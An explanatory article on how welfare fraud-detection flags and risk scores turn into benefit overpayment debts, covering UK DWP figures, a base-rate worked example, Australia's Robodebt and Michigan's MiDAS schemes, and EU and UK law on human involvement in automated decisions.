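# Human decisions on benefit overpayments flagged by fraud-detection algorithms

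## How does an algorithm's flag become a benefit debt?

Welfare agencies calculate benefits from facts that change often, such as a claimant's earnings, savings, rent and household members. If one of those facts is wrong or out of date, or the agency mishandles it, the claimant may receive more than the rules allow. The excess is an overpayment, and agencies usually want it back. No agency can re-examine every claim, so many now use computer programs to flag claims that may be wrong. A flag is a reason to check the claim, and several separate decisions come between it and a demand for money. People disagree about whether a member of staff must decide each case, and what that person has to do for the decision to be more than a formality.

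### What causes overpayments

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits in Britain, sorts overpayments by cause. It records fraud where the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, the claimant should have understood the effect on the award, and there is some evidence or suspicion of intent. Claimant error is the same failure with no sign of intent. Official error is a delay, a failure to act or a mistaken assessment by the agency, to which nobody outside government materially contributed.

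A specialist team checks a sample of claims each year to estimate how common each cause is. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated that overpayments were 3.2% of spending in 2025–26. A minister repeated that figure in October in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The table also gives amounts of money from *Report on Accounts* (2026), an audit of DWP by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

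| Cause | All DWP benefits | Share of all benefit spending | Share of Universal Credit spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | £6.8bn | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Claimant error | £2.0bn | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Official error | £1.1bn | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Total | £9.9bn | 3.2% | 8.5% |

The figures in the table are shares of money. Overpayments look more widespread when counted by claim, as 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims contained one. Official error also looks larger when counted by debt. *Written Evidence* to Parliament from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, reports that in 2023–24 DWP recorded 686,756 new Universal Credit debts caused by official error.

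"Fraud" in these statistics requires only a suspicion of intent, so the £6.8 billion is not a total of proven offences. The boundary between the claimant's mistakes and the agency's is also disputed. DWP sometimes records a claimant error when someone fails to declare income from another benefit, even though DWP pays that benefit and holds the record. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018–19 that these are official errors. The headline total also leaves out about £1 billion of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, that went to people whom DWP would not expect to know that they had a change to report.

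The overpayment rate is higher for unemployment insurance in the United States, at 12.65% for 2025, or about $4.6 billion, according to the US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. State agencies investigate about 24,000 sampled cases a year, according to the department's *UI Payment Integrity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* reports 14.9% on a wider measure, which adds underpayments and payments that agencies lacked the documents to judge. The report treats fraud as one subset of improper payments, and the most common root cause it lists for unemployment insurance is that the paying agency cannot access existing information it needs to check a payment.

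### What a match or a score can show about one person

The older tool for flagging claims is data matching, in which a program compares benefit records with other records, such as tax or bank data, and lists the discrepancies. The newer tool is the risk score, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent, made by a model trained on past cases. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, used 51 freedom of information requests to piece together how DWP used both. DWP matched its records against those of other public bodies, a credit reference agency (to find undeclared partners) and banks (to find undeclared savings and stays abroad). It had also built at least five scoring models, four of which were still pilots at the time of the requests. Claims flagged by either tool went to at least one caseworker.

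Suppose that bank data show £8,000 in the account of a claimant who declared no savings. The claimant may have hidden the money, or may be holding it for a relative. The account may belong to somebody with a similar name. Or the claimant may have reported the money months ago to an office that never updated the file, which would be an official error. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which governs a large British data-matching programme, rules out assuming fraud or error before an investigation and says that the investigation requires human decision-making. In a small DWP trial of bank data in 2017, fewer than a third of the cases identified involved fraud or error, according to the Public Law Project.

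A risk score is less specific to the individual than a match. If a model is well calibrated, a score of 30% means that about 30 of every 100 claims with similar features will prove wrong, but it cannot show which 30. A match at least lets the reviewer, the member of staff who examines the flagged case, ask the claimant something specific, such as whether an account is theirs, while a high score alone gives the claimant no fact to admit, explain or deny. The score also depends on which past claims the agency investigated and how well it judged them.

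The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error could save government billions* mentions other techniques, including network analysis and anomaly detection, which also produce leads. Outside data can affect payments more directly. Civil Service World's *Eyes on the prize* describes how DWP uses the tax authority's earnings records to work out how much Universal Credit to pay. A mistake in those records can therefore change a payment without any flag.

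### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, 500 of which (5%) contain an overpayment, and staff have time to examine 1,000. If they picked those at random, they would expect to find 50 overpayments. If they examined 1,000 claims flagged by a model that does three times better than chance, they would expect to find 150. The other 850 flagged claims would be correct, and 350 overpayments would remain among the 9,000 claims that nobody examines. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported roughly this threefold improvement for a DWP model screening requests for Universal Credit advances.

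The share of flagged claims that are wrong equals the share of all claims that are wrong, multiplied by the model's improvement over chance. Here that is 5% × 3, or 15%. The model is clearly useful to the agency, because the same staff find three times as many errors as they would by checking claims at random, but a person's flagged claim still has an 85% chance of being correct.

If 20% of claims contained an overpayment, which is close to the real figure for Universal Credit, an algorithm whose flags were right three times as often as random selection would be right 60% of the time. But the official figure counts any error above 10p a week, so an agency looking only for errors large enough to pursue would start from a lower rate.

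Review does not eliminate the problem either. Suppose the reviewers recognise all 150 overpayments but wrongly uphold the flag in one in ten of the 850 correct claims. They would decide 91.5% of the cases correctly, but 85 of the 235 debts they issue (36%) would be false debts, which demand money to which the claimant was entitled.

### The stages between flag and debt

Universal Credit is a good example of how a flag becomes a debt, because its rules separate the steps. *Dealing with UC overpayments* (Shaw, 2026), a Child Poverty Action Group guide for welfare advisers, sets out most of these steps in order.

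After a claim is flagged, a reviewer gathers facts from the claimant, third parties and the agency's own files. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything DWP holds about a claimant. The agency may also stop payments at this stage, before anyone has decided that the claim is wrong. The Public Law Project cites evidence that DWP at one time suspended every case that a machine-learning model referred to its fraud investigators. It also reports that some people lost their only income indefinitely without being told clearly what they had to prove.

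The next step is a new decision on entitlement. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cannot recover an overpayment until it has changed the original decision awarding the benefit for the period in question and has told the claimant, usually through an amended payment statement. Shaw points out that this requirement gives the claimant a decision to challenge. DWP guidance on older benefits also requires a new entitlement decision first, followed where appropriate by an offset for benefit already paid.

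No one can calculate the amount until then, and it may be very different from the discrepancy that set off the flag. If the £8,000 in the bank account does belong to the claimant, the overpayment is the difference between the award they received and the lower one they were due, because Universal Credit falls once savings exceed £6,000. That difference might be £100 over three months (again an invented figure). For the next three months DWP must treat the savings as £7,900, because a claimant on the correct award would have spent some of the savings on living costs. After a year the debt would be somewhat under £400. A reviewer who missed this rule would ask for too much even though the match was accurate.

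Fault is a separate question, and its importance depends on the benefit. For Personal Independence Payment, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can normally recover an overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something. A claimant keeps a Housing Benefit overpayment that arose from official error if they did not contribute to the error and could not reasonably have noticed it. Universal Credit overpayments are recoverable whatever the cause, including official error, so fault mainly decides whether a penalty is added to the debt. Under DWP's staff guidance in *Overpayments*, a decision maker considers a £50 civil penalty when a claimant was negligent or had no reasonable excuse, and records the reasons and evidence. For suspected fraud, DWP may offer a larger penalty as an alternative to prosecution. DWP has rescinded almost 200 fraud penalties issued between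 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026).

After notifying a claimant of the debt, DWP recovers it, most often by deductions from later payments. Its current policy caps these at 15% of the standard allowance, which is £63.74 a month for a single person aged 25 or over. DWP can also take money from wages or go to court. The Public Law Project's *From Pillar to Post* (2024) found that the system relies on claimants to report hardship after the first deduction has left them short of money.

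Claimants have two remaining remedies, appeal and waiver. They can appeal against the entitlement decision, the amount or the civil penalty, but only after asking DWP to reconsider. If they accept that the sum is right, they can ask DWP to waive it, for example because of illness or because DWP had assured them that the award was correct. Waiver is at DWP's discretion, and claimants cannot appeal to a tribunal against a refusal, although a court can review whether the refusal was lawful. According to the Public Law Project, DWP granted 26 waiver requests in 2022.

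### Where the person stands, and what they do there

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before an algorithm's output takes effect, but it doesn't specify which output or which effect. An official can be in the loop by choosing which flags to pursue, checking the sum, approving a penalty or lowering a monthly deduction, without ever asking whether the claimant was entitled to the money. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, some staff reviewed debts but were told to check only the calculation. British ministers have promised that a final decision on eligibility based on new bank-data checks will always involve a human agent, but the Public Law Project objects that this wording may not cover an interim decision to suspend payment.

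The degree of human involvement also varies. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to overseeing AI in American public benefits, describes practices that range from approving or rejecting a recommendation to using an algorithm's output as a tool in making one's own decision. For overpayments, four arrangements cover most of this range.

In a fully automatic process, the system turns the flag into a calculation and a notice, and nobody looks at the case unless the claimant complains. In the invented example, that would send demands to all 850 people whose claims were correct. Under human sign-off, the system prepares a complete decision and a member of staff approves or rejects it. Rejecting it is more work, because it requires an investigation rather than a click. In a human decision with algorithmic advice, the reviewer gathers the facts before reaching a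 conclusion, and can use the score or match as one item of evidence. Finally, the algorithm may only put claims in a queue. The reviewer then works out entitlement from the evidence, as for a claim drawn at random, without seeing a score or proposed result. In practice, this last arrangement still works partly as advice, because a reviewer who knows how claims enter the queue knows that a computer found something suspicious.

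The arrangements also need very different amounts of staff time, which helps to explain why agencies might drift towards sign-off. If approving a prepared decision takes five minutes, 1,000 flags take about 83 hours. If establishing the facts takes three hours a case, they take 3,000 hours. In *Five lessons*, Reddaway, writing as the National Audit Office's director of fraud and propriety, argues that economising on investigation defeats the purpose even financially, because money spent on analytics is wasted without people to investigate what the tools flag. Reddaway adds that departments have often had too few qualified staff to do this.

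## What happened when overpayments were decided without staff?

Australia and the US state of Michigan each built a system that turned discrepancies in data into debts with little or no investigation by staff. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. Michigan's, called MiDAS, made fraud findings by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. Both governments later refunded money and settled long court cases. The two schemes are weaker evidence than they seem for having staff decide each flagged case, because both agencies changed other things when they removed staff, and some of those changes would have done harm even if staff had made the decisions.

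### What staff did before Robodebt

Australia pays its main working-age benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. Claimants reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single total for the tax year. The government had matched these records since 1991, according to Whiteford (2021) in *Debt by design*.

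Before 2015, a discrepancy only started an investigation. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of what changed. Each year staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the claimant to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after that. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over a longer period, but only in limited circumstances, and often because the claimant agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

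Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken staff more than 40 years at the old pace. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself. To reach those numbers, the department began to treat the tax office's figure as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed it. Officers used to ask employers for the records, but under Robodebt claimants had to disprove the discrepancy themselves online. Some of the earnings were about five years old, although the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months.

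Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 and wrote that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they were preparing the submission.

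### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight (a simplified, invented income test). Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. They then lose their job, and for the other 13 fortnights they earn nothing and receive the full A$500. They report all of this correctly, so they have not been overpaid.

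The tax office recorded A$26,000 in earnings for this person. The system divides this by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person had no job. Earnings of A$1,000 reduce the benefit by half of A$800, or A$400, leaving an entitlement of A$100. The person received A$500, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,200 in all. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be A$520.

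A second person might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claim the benefit for 13 of them and declare no earnings. That person really would have been overpaid, by A$5,200. The tax office's record would again be A$26,000, so the annual total is the same for someone who owes A$5,200 and someone who owes nothing. Payslips or the employer's payroll records would show the difference.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. A claimant who was on benefit all year and failed to declare income of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights would have been overpaid A$1,300. Averaged over the year, that income is A$200 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit.

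The real system was somewhat more refined than this. It often spread earnings over the period of employment the employer had given, and it had some rules for varied circumstances. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the tax year, and averaging is only reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford reports that in 2018 the pay of about a quarter of Australian employees, and 51% of casual workers, varied between pay periods. Steady earnings were much rarer among benefit claimants, at fewer than one in ten in the department's data, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*.

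### From the letter to the debt

The department first sent claimants a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off these letters so that people would have to reply online. It also instructed compliance officers to send people to the website. The letters went to whatever postal address or online account the department had on record, which was often out of date for people who had stopped claiming years before. Whiteford found that more than half of the reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned former claimants.

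A claimant could end up with an averaged debt in three ways: by not replying, by replying without evidence that the department accepted, or by agreeing with the tax office's figure. The third way meant that people could incur a debt by answering honestly. The person in the example did earn A$26,000 that year and would have had every reason to confirm it, because the website did not warn them that the department would then spread the money over fortnights in which they had been out of work.

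The department's 2015 pilots gave it good reason to expect that most people would not respond, because only about 40% of claimants had made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's conclusion that, based on the pilot results, 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead with the full online version in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

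The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. The department deducted money from current claimants' benefits, and used debt collectors and seized tax refunds to recover it from former claimants. Some people first learned of the debt when a collector contacted them. By early 2017 the press was reporting a young man's suicide, and the commission later found that a number of people with alleged debts had taken their own lives.

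### How Robodebt ended

The scheme continued for almost three years after these problems became public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in April 2017 that about 20% of contacts with claimants had ended without a debt, much the same as under the manual process. This similarity is weak evidence that automation had not made the results worse. Claimants who did not reply got a debt automatically, so the other 80% cannot be counted as confirmed overpayments. The manual process had also started with the most suspicious files, so the far larger and less selective group of automated cases should have produced a higher share without a debt.

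The Ombudsman also accepted that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

Some claimants won their appeals. Between April and September 2017, Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled in five cases that the department could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The department dealt with those individual cases and otherwise carried on. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When Masterton, a former student, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced the debt to zero, which ended the case before the judge could rule on averaging.

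A second former student, Amato, learned of a debt of just over A$3,200 when the government took a tax refund of about A$1,700 towards it. After Amato sued, according to Whiteford, Centrelink finally asked the employers for their records and recalculated the debt as A$1.48. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not on its own satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government had announced a few days earlier that it would stop relying on such data.

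In the class action that followed, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney's wider count is 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. All of these figures include some people who really had been overpaid, at least in part, so they are not totals of false debts. The department had never collected the evidence needed to show how many debts were false.

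The government refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. The judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered much more evidence, and its July 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia set aside the earlier settlement, approved a further A$475 million in compensation and allowed a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, SBS reported. Carney puts the total cost to the government at A$2.4 billion, well over the A$1.7 billion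 that the original package was supposed to save.

### How MiDAS turned discrepancies into fraud

Robodebt produced claims that people owed money, while Michigan's system also produced findings that they had committed fraud, which is a judgment about intent. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system in 2013 with the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). At about the same time, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

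MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It also averaged wages, spreading a quarter's total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefit for the other seven. MiDAS would treat them as having earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, and so as having hidden wages while claiming.

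When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants no longer received benefits and had no reason to check the account, and the agency did not write, email or phone to alert them. If a claimant failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then sent a letter, often to the wrong address, that demanded money without giving the facts behind the finding. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most found out too late. Staff left more than 90% of calls to the agency's help line unanswered.

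Gilman takes many of these details from a federal appeals court's summary of the facts, which drew in part on the claimants' complaint. But the amounts were clearly large. The agency demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and the state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and taking money from wages.

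Northern Express describes a claimant, Martin, who worked part-time while on benefit. Martin's employer paid every two weeks, but the agency asked for weekly figures, so Martin reported half of each payment for each week. The employer reported the actual pay for each week. MiDAS detected the mismatch and classified it as fraud without human review. A reviewer who added up the two weeks in any pay period should have found that the totals agreed.

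### What the state found when it checked

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, the press and a federal lawsuit. It then began reviewing past cases. The most quoted figure comes from early in this review, when the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

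The final results covered many more cases and separated the findings the computer made alone from those in which it had referred the case to an investigator. The table gives the numbers from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column and the percentage in the bottom row were calculated from the agency's figures.

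| How the agency first handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud, but the claimant could still have owed money. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases were overpayments that MiDAS had wrongly labelled as fraud, because the claimants had not intended to defraud anyone. The 85% is therefore not a rate of false debts.

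The agency later reversed 44% of the cases that reached an investigator, about half the rate for cases decided without staff. This is the best evidence from either scheme that staff made a difference, but it does not show how much of the gap was due to them, because the agency did not assign cases at random. If the computer tended to refer cases with more evidence of fraud, their reversal rate would have been lower even if the investigators had added nothing. The agency said only that these cases had "some level of staff involvement", which might mean a full investigation or a brief look. Even the lower rate was poor, since the investigators, or the rules they worked under, had produced almost 10,000 accusations of fraud that the agency later withdrew.

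A few months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had explained many of these reversals. It covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, 47.5% of which the agency had reversed. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. So about 34 of every 100 cases were reversed because of averaging, which staff involvement had not prevented, and about 13 for other reasons.

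The court cases took much longer than the review. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to have a person review each fraud allegation, and the legislature passed a law requiring human involvement. The agency also began refunding $20.8 million. *Bauserman*, a class action over the agency's failure to give claimants a fair process, ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement. In *Cahoo*, claimants sued state officials and the companies that had supplied the system. Two of the companies settled for a total of $180,000, and the courts dismissed the officials from the case. A third suit, *Saunders*, led to a $55 million settlement for people who had to repay before the agency had resolved their appeals. That settlement was still awaiting final approval in April 2025. Gilman notes that other claimants allege the agency has broken the 2017 agreement.

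### Would staff have prevented the harm?

In both places, the agencies used a rule that gave wrong answers, made claimants disprove the results, notified them poorly, and had too few staff looking at the cases. A reviewer could have fixed some of these faults much more easily than others.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia declared that a Robodebt decision was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate. None of the court's conditions concerned the use of a computer, so an official who made the same decision on the same evidence would also have acted unlawfully.

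In 2015 the Australian department ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases. Its successor, Services Australia, lists this version as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is Australia's system for taxing wages as people earn them). If the claimant did not respond, staff still used the tax office's data to raise a debt.

The reversed burden of proof also does not depend on whether a person or a computer decides. Whiteford points out that Australian law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but Robodebt in effect made claimants disprove it. If an agency treats a claimant's silence as an admission, a reviewer who opens the file finds a discrepancy and no evidence to counter it. Gilman describes the same shift in the burden of proof in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

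Staff could have done more about poor notice. An officer who gets no reply can look for another address or phone the claimant. In the Michigan cases that had already had some staff involvement, 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. But much of this needed no human judgement. The agencies could have sent a reminder by post or printed a phone number on the letter.

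The clearest effect of the loss of staff itself was on scale. Whiteford reports that Australian reviews rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in 2016–17. Even if staff had applied the averaging rule exactly as the computer did, they would have produced far fewer false debts before a court stopped them. Staff might also have noticed that the results made no sense, and some did. One Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. The commission's account in Self Employed Australia also includes a whistleblower's complaint that officers "are not allowed to check" the automated result against evidence that the claimant or employer had already provided. The department later took on many temporary staff because the website had failed and people needed help, but the scheme continued.

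Human reviewers would probably have stopped most of the false debts if they had been required to obtain employers' records, as officers routinely did before 2015, and had been given time to do it. The strongest evidence is Amato's debt, which fell from A$3,200 to A$1.48 as soon as somebody obtained those records. Reviewers whose job was to apply the average would still have issued the false debts, but more slowly.

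A further difficulty for the claim is that a computer could have prevented many of the same debts if the department had programmed it never to raise one without evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. None of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a human decision in every case. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

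But such a rule would miss some real overpayments unless someone then collected the evidence. Michigan learned this during its review, when it withdrew fraud findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. The agency reported that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide one.

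## When does the law require a human decision, and what counts as one?

Lawmakers can require a member of staff to decide before a debt takes effect, or they can let a computer decide and give the claimant a right to have a person look at the case afterwards. EU law generally requires a person to decide, but member states may pass laws that let a computer do it. British law has generally allowed computer decisions since February 2026, provided that claimants can get a person to intervene afterwards. American law deals more with evidence, notice and hearings than with whether the decision-maker is human. After Robodebt, Australia's government promised a general law on automated decisions, but it had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

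### The European Union's general ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A decision that somebody owes the state money has legal effects. Claimants do not have to invoke the right, because the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

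Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions to the ban. A computer may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A state benefit is not normally a contract, and consent means little when someone needs the money to live on, so welfare agencies depend on the third exception.

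Article 22 of the GDPR lets national law authorise fully automated decisions, and Germany has used this exception. Section 31a of the tenth book of its social code allows a computer to issue a benefit decision if nothing about the individual case calls for an official. The agency must still consider important facts supplied by the claimant that the automated process would miss. Article 22 is stricter about automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records that many disability benefits depend on. Such decisions require either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

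Under Article 22, an agency cannot remove staff from overpayment decisions on its own initiative. A legislature can authorise the change if it attaches protections, so the article does not guarantee that a person will decide every case. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that governments had delayed a vote on the proposal because they disagreed about its content.

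### When a score is already the decision

An agency might avoid the ban by having a member of staff approve whatever the computer recommends. The main judgment on this problem is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

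The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two steps in the reasoning. First, the German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the score in effect decided the outcome. Second, the judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would be unable to use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

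A fraud flag could meet this test. Suppose a tax authority sends a benefits agency a risk score for each claimant, and the agency's staff turn nearly every high score into a debt. The tax authority is then in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the agency runs the model itself, the worry about a gap is weaker, because one body holds both the score and the claimant's file. But the first step in the court's reasoning still applies, because the agency's staff can follow a score as closely as a bank can.

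A high rate of agreement is not enough to prove that staff are drawing strongly on a score. If a data match were right 95% of the time, reviewers who investigated every case properly would uphold about 95% of its flags. In the worked example earlier, however, only 15% of the flagged claims contained an overpayment, so reviewers who upheld 95% of them would almost certainly be following the flags rather than the evidence. A court would have to look at how reviewers reached their decisions, especially what they did when the evidence contradicted the flag.

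The answer can also differ between stages of the same case. If a high score automatically stops someone's payments, the suspension is an automated decision, even if a person later investigates and decides on entitlement. A flag that only queues a claim for checking probably falls outside Article 22, since a request for payslips is unlikely to count as a legal or similarly significant effect.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

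The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The word "reclaim" covers the recovery of overpayments. A model that ranks claims for investigation does not itself reclaim money, and the Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as fraud scoring normally does.

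The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A model trained on past cases would count, but Robodebt's averaging formula and a simple comparison of two databases probably would not. A government could therefore repeat Robodebt without falling under the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Article 14 of the Act requires systems on the high-risk list to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it), and disregard or reverse a result. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

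None of this requires a person to decide each case, so one official could oversee thousands of results and step in when something looked wrong. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators could therefore have required a human check on every result for benefits, but they did not.

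The duties for listed high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on human decisions about benefits.

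### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

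An agency may now generally let a computer make a significant decision about someone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health records, the agency also needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that permits the decision.

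The change has a limited effect on benefits, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation, and the old Article 22 had an exception for decisions authorised by law.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The same words appear in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, which would matter if an overpayment led to a criminal investigation. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes involvement, which happens while the agency is making the decision, from intervention, which is a remedy after a computer has made it. The new safeguards impose several duties on the agency but do not apply if there was meaningful involvement, so the agency has a reason to describe even a quick approval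 as meaningful. The claimant would still have the ordinary right to challenge a benefit decision.

Much depends on how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interprets "meaningful". Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. In its March draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO committed to developing a statutory code of practice as well. The code was still in preparation in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

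### The promise about bank data

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, for example by holding more than £16,000. Ministers promised a human decision, and the House of Lords tried to write that promise into the Act, but the government replaced the Lords' wording with a weaker version.

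The Lords' Amendment 84 to the UK's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* said that a bank's flag could not on its own be reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud. It also required a person "with appropriate seniority and experience" to review the bank's information before the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspended or changed a benefit, or used certain investigative powers. The government's replacement requires DWP to consider all the relevant information it holds, including information that did not come from the banks. It mentions an individual official only in the part on demanding information for a fraud investigation, which an "authorised officer" decides whether to do. The parts on suspending payments and changing entitlement refer to the Secretary of State.

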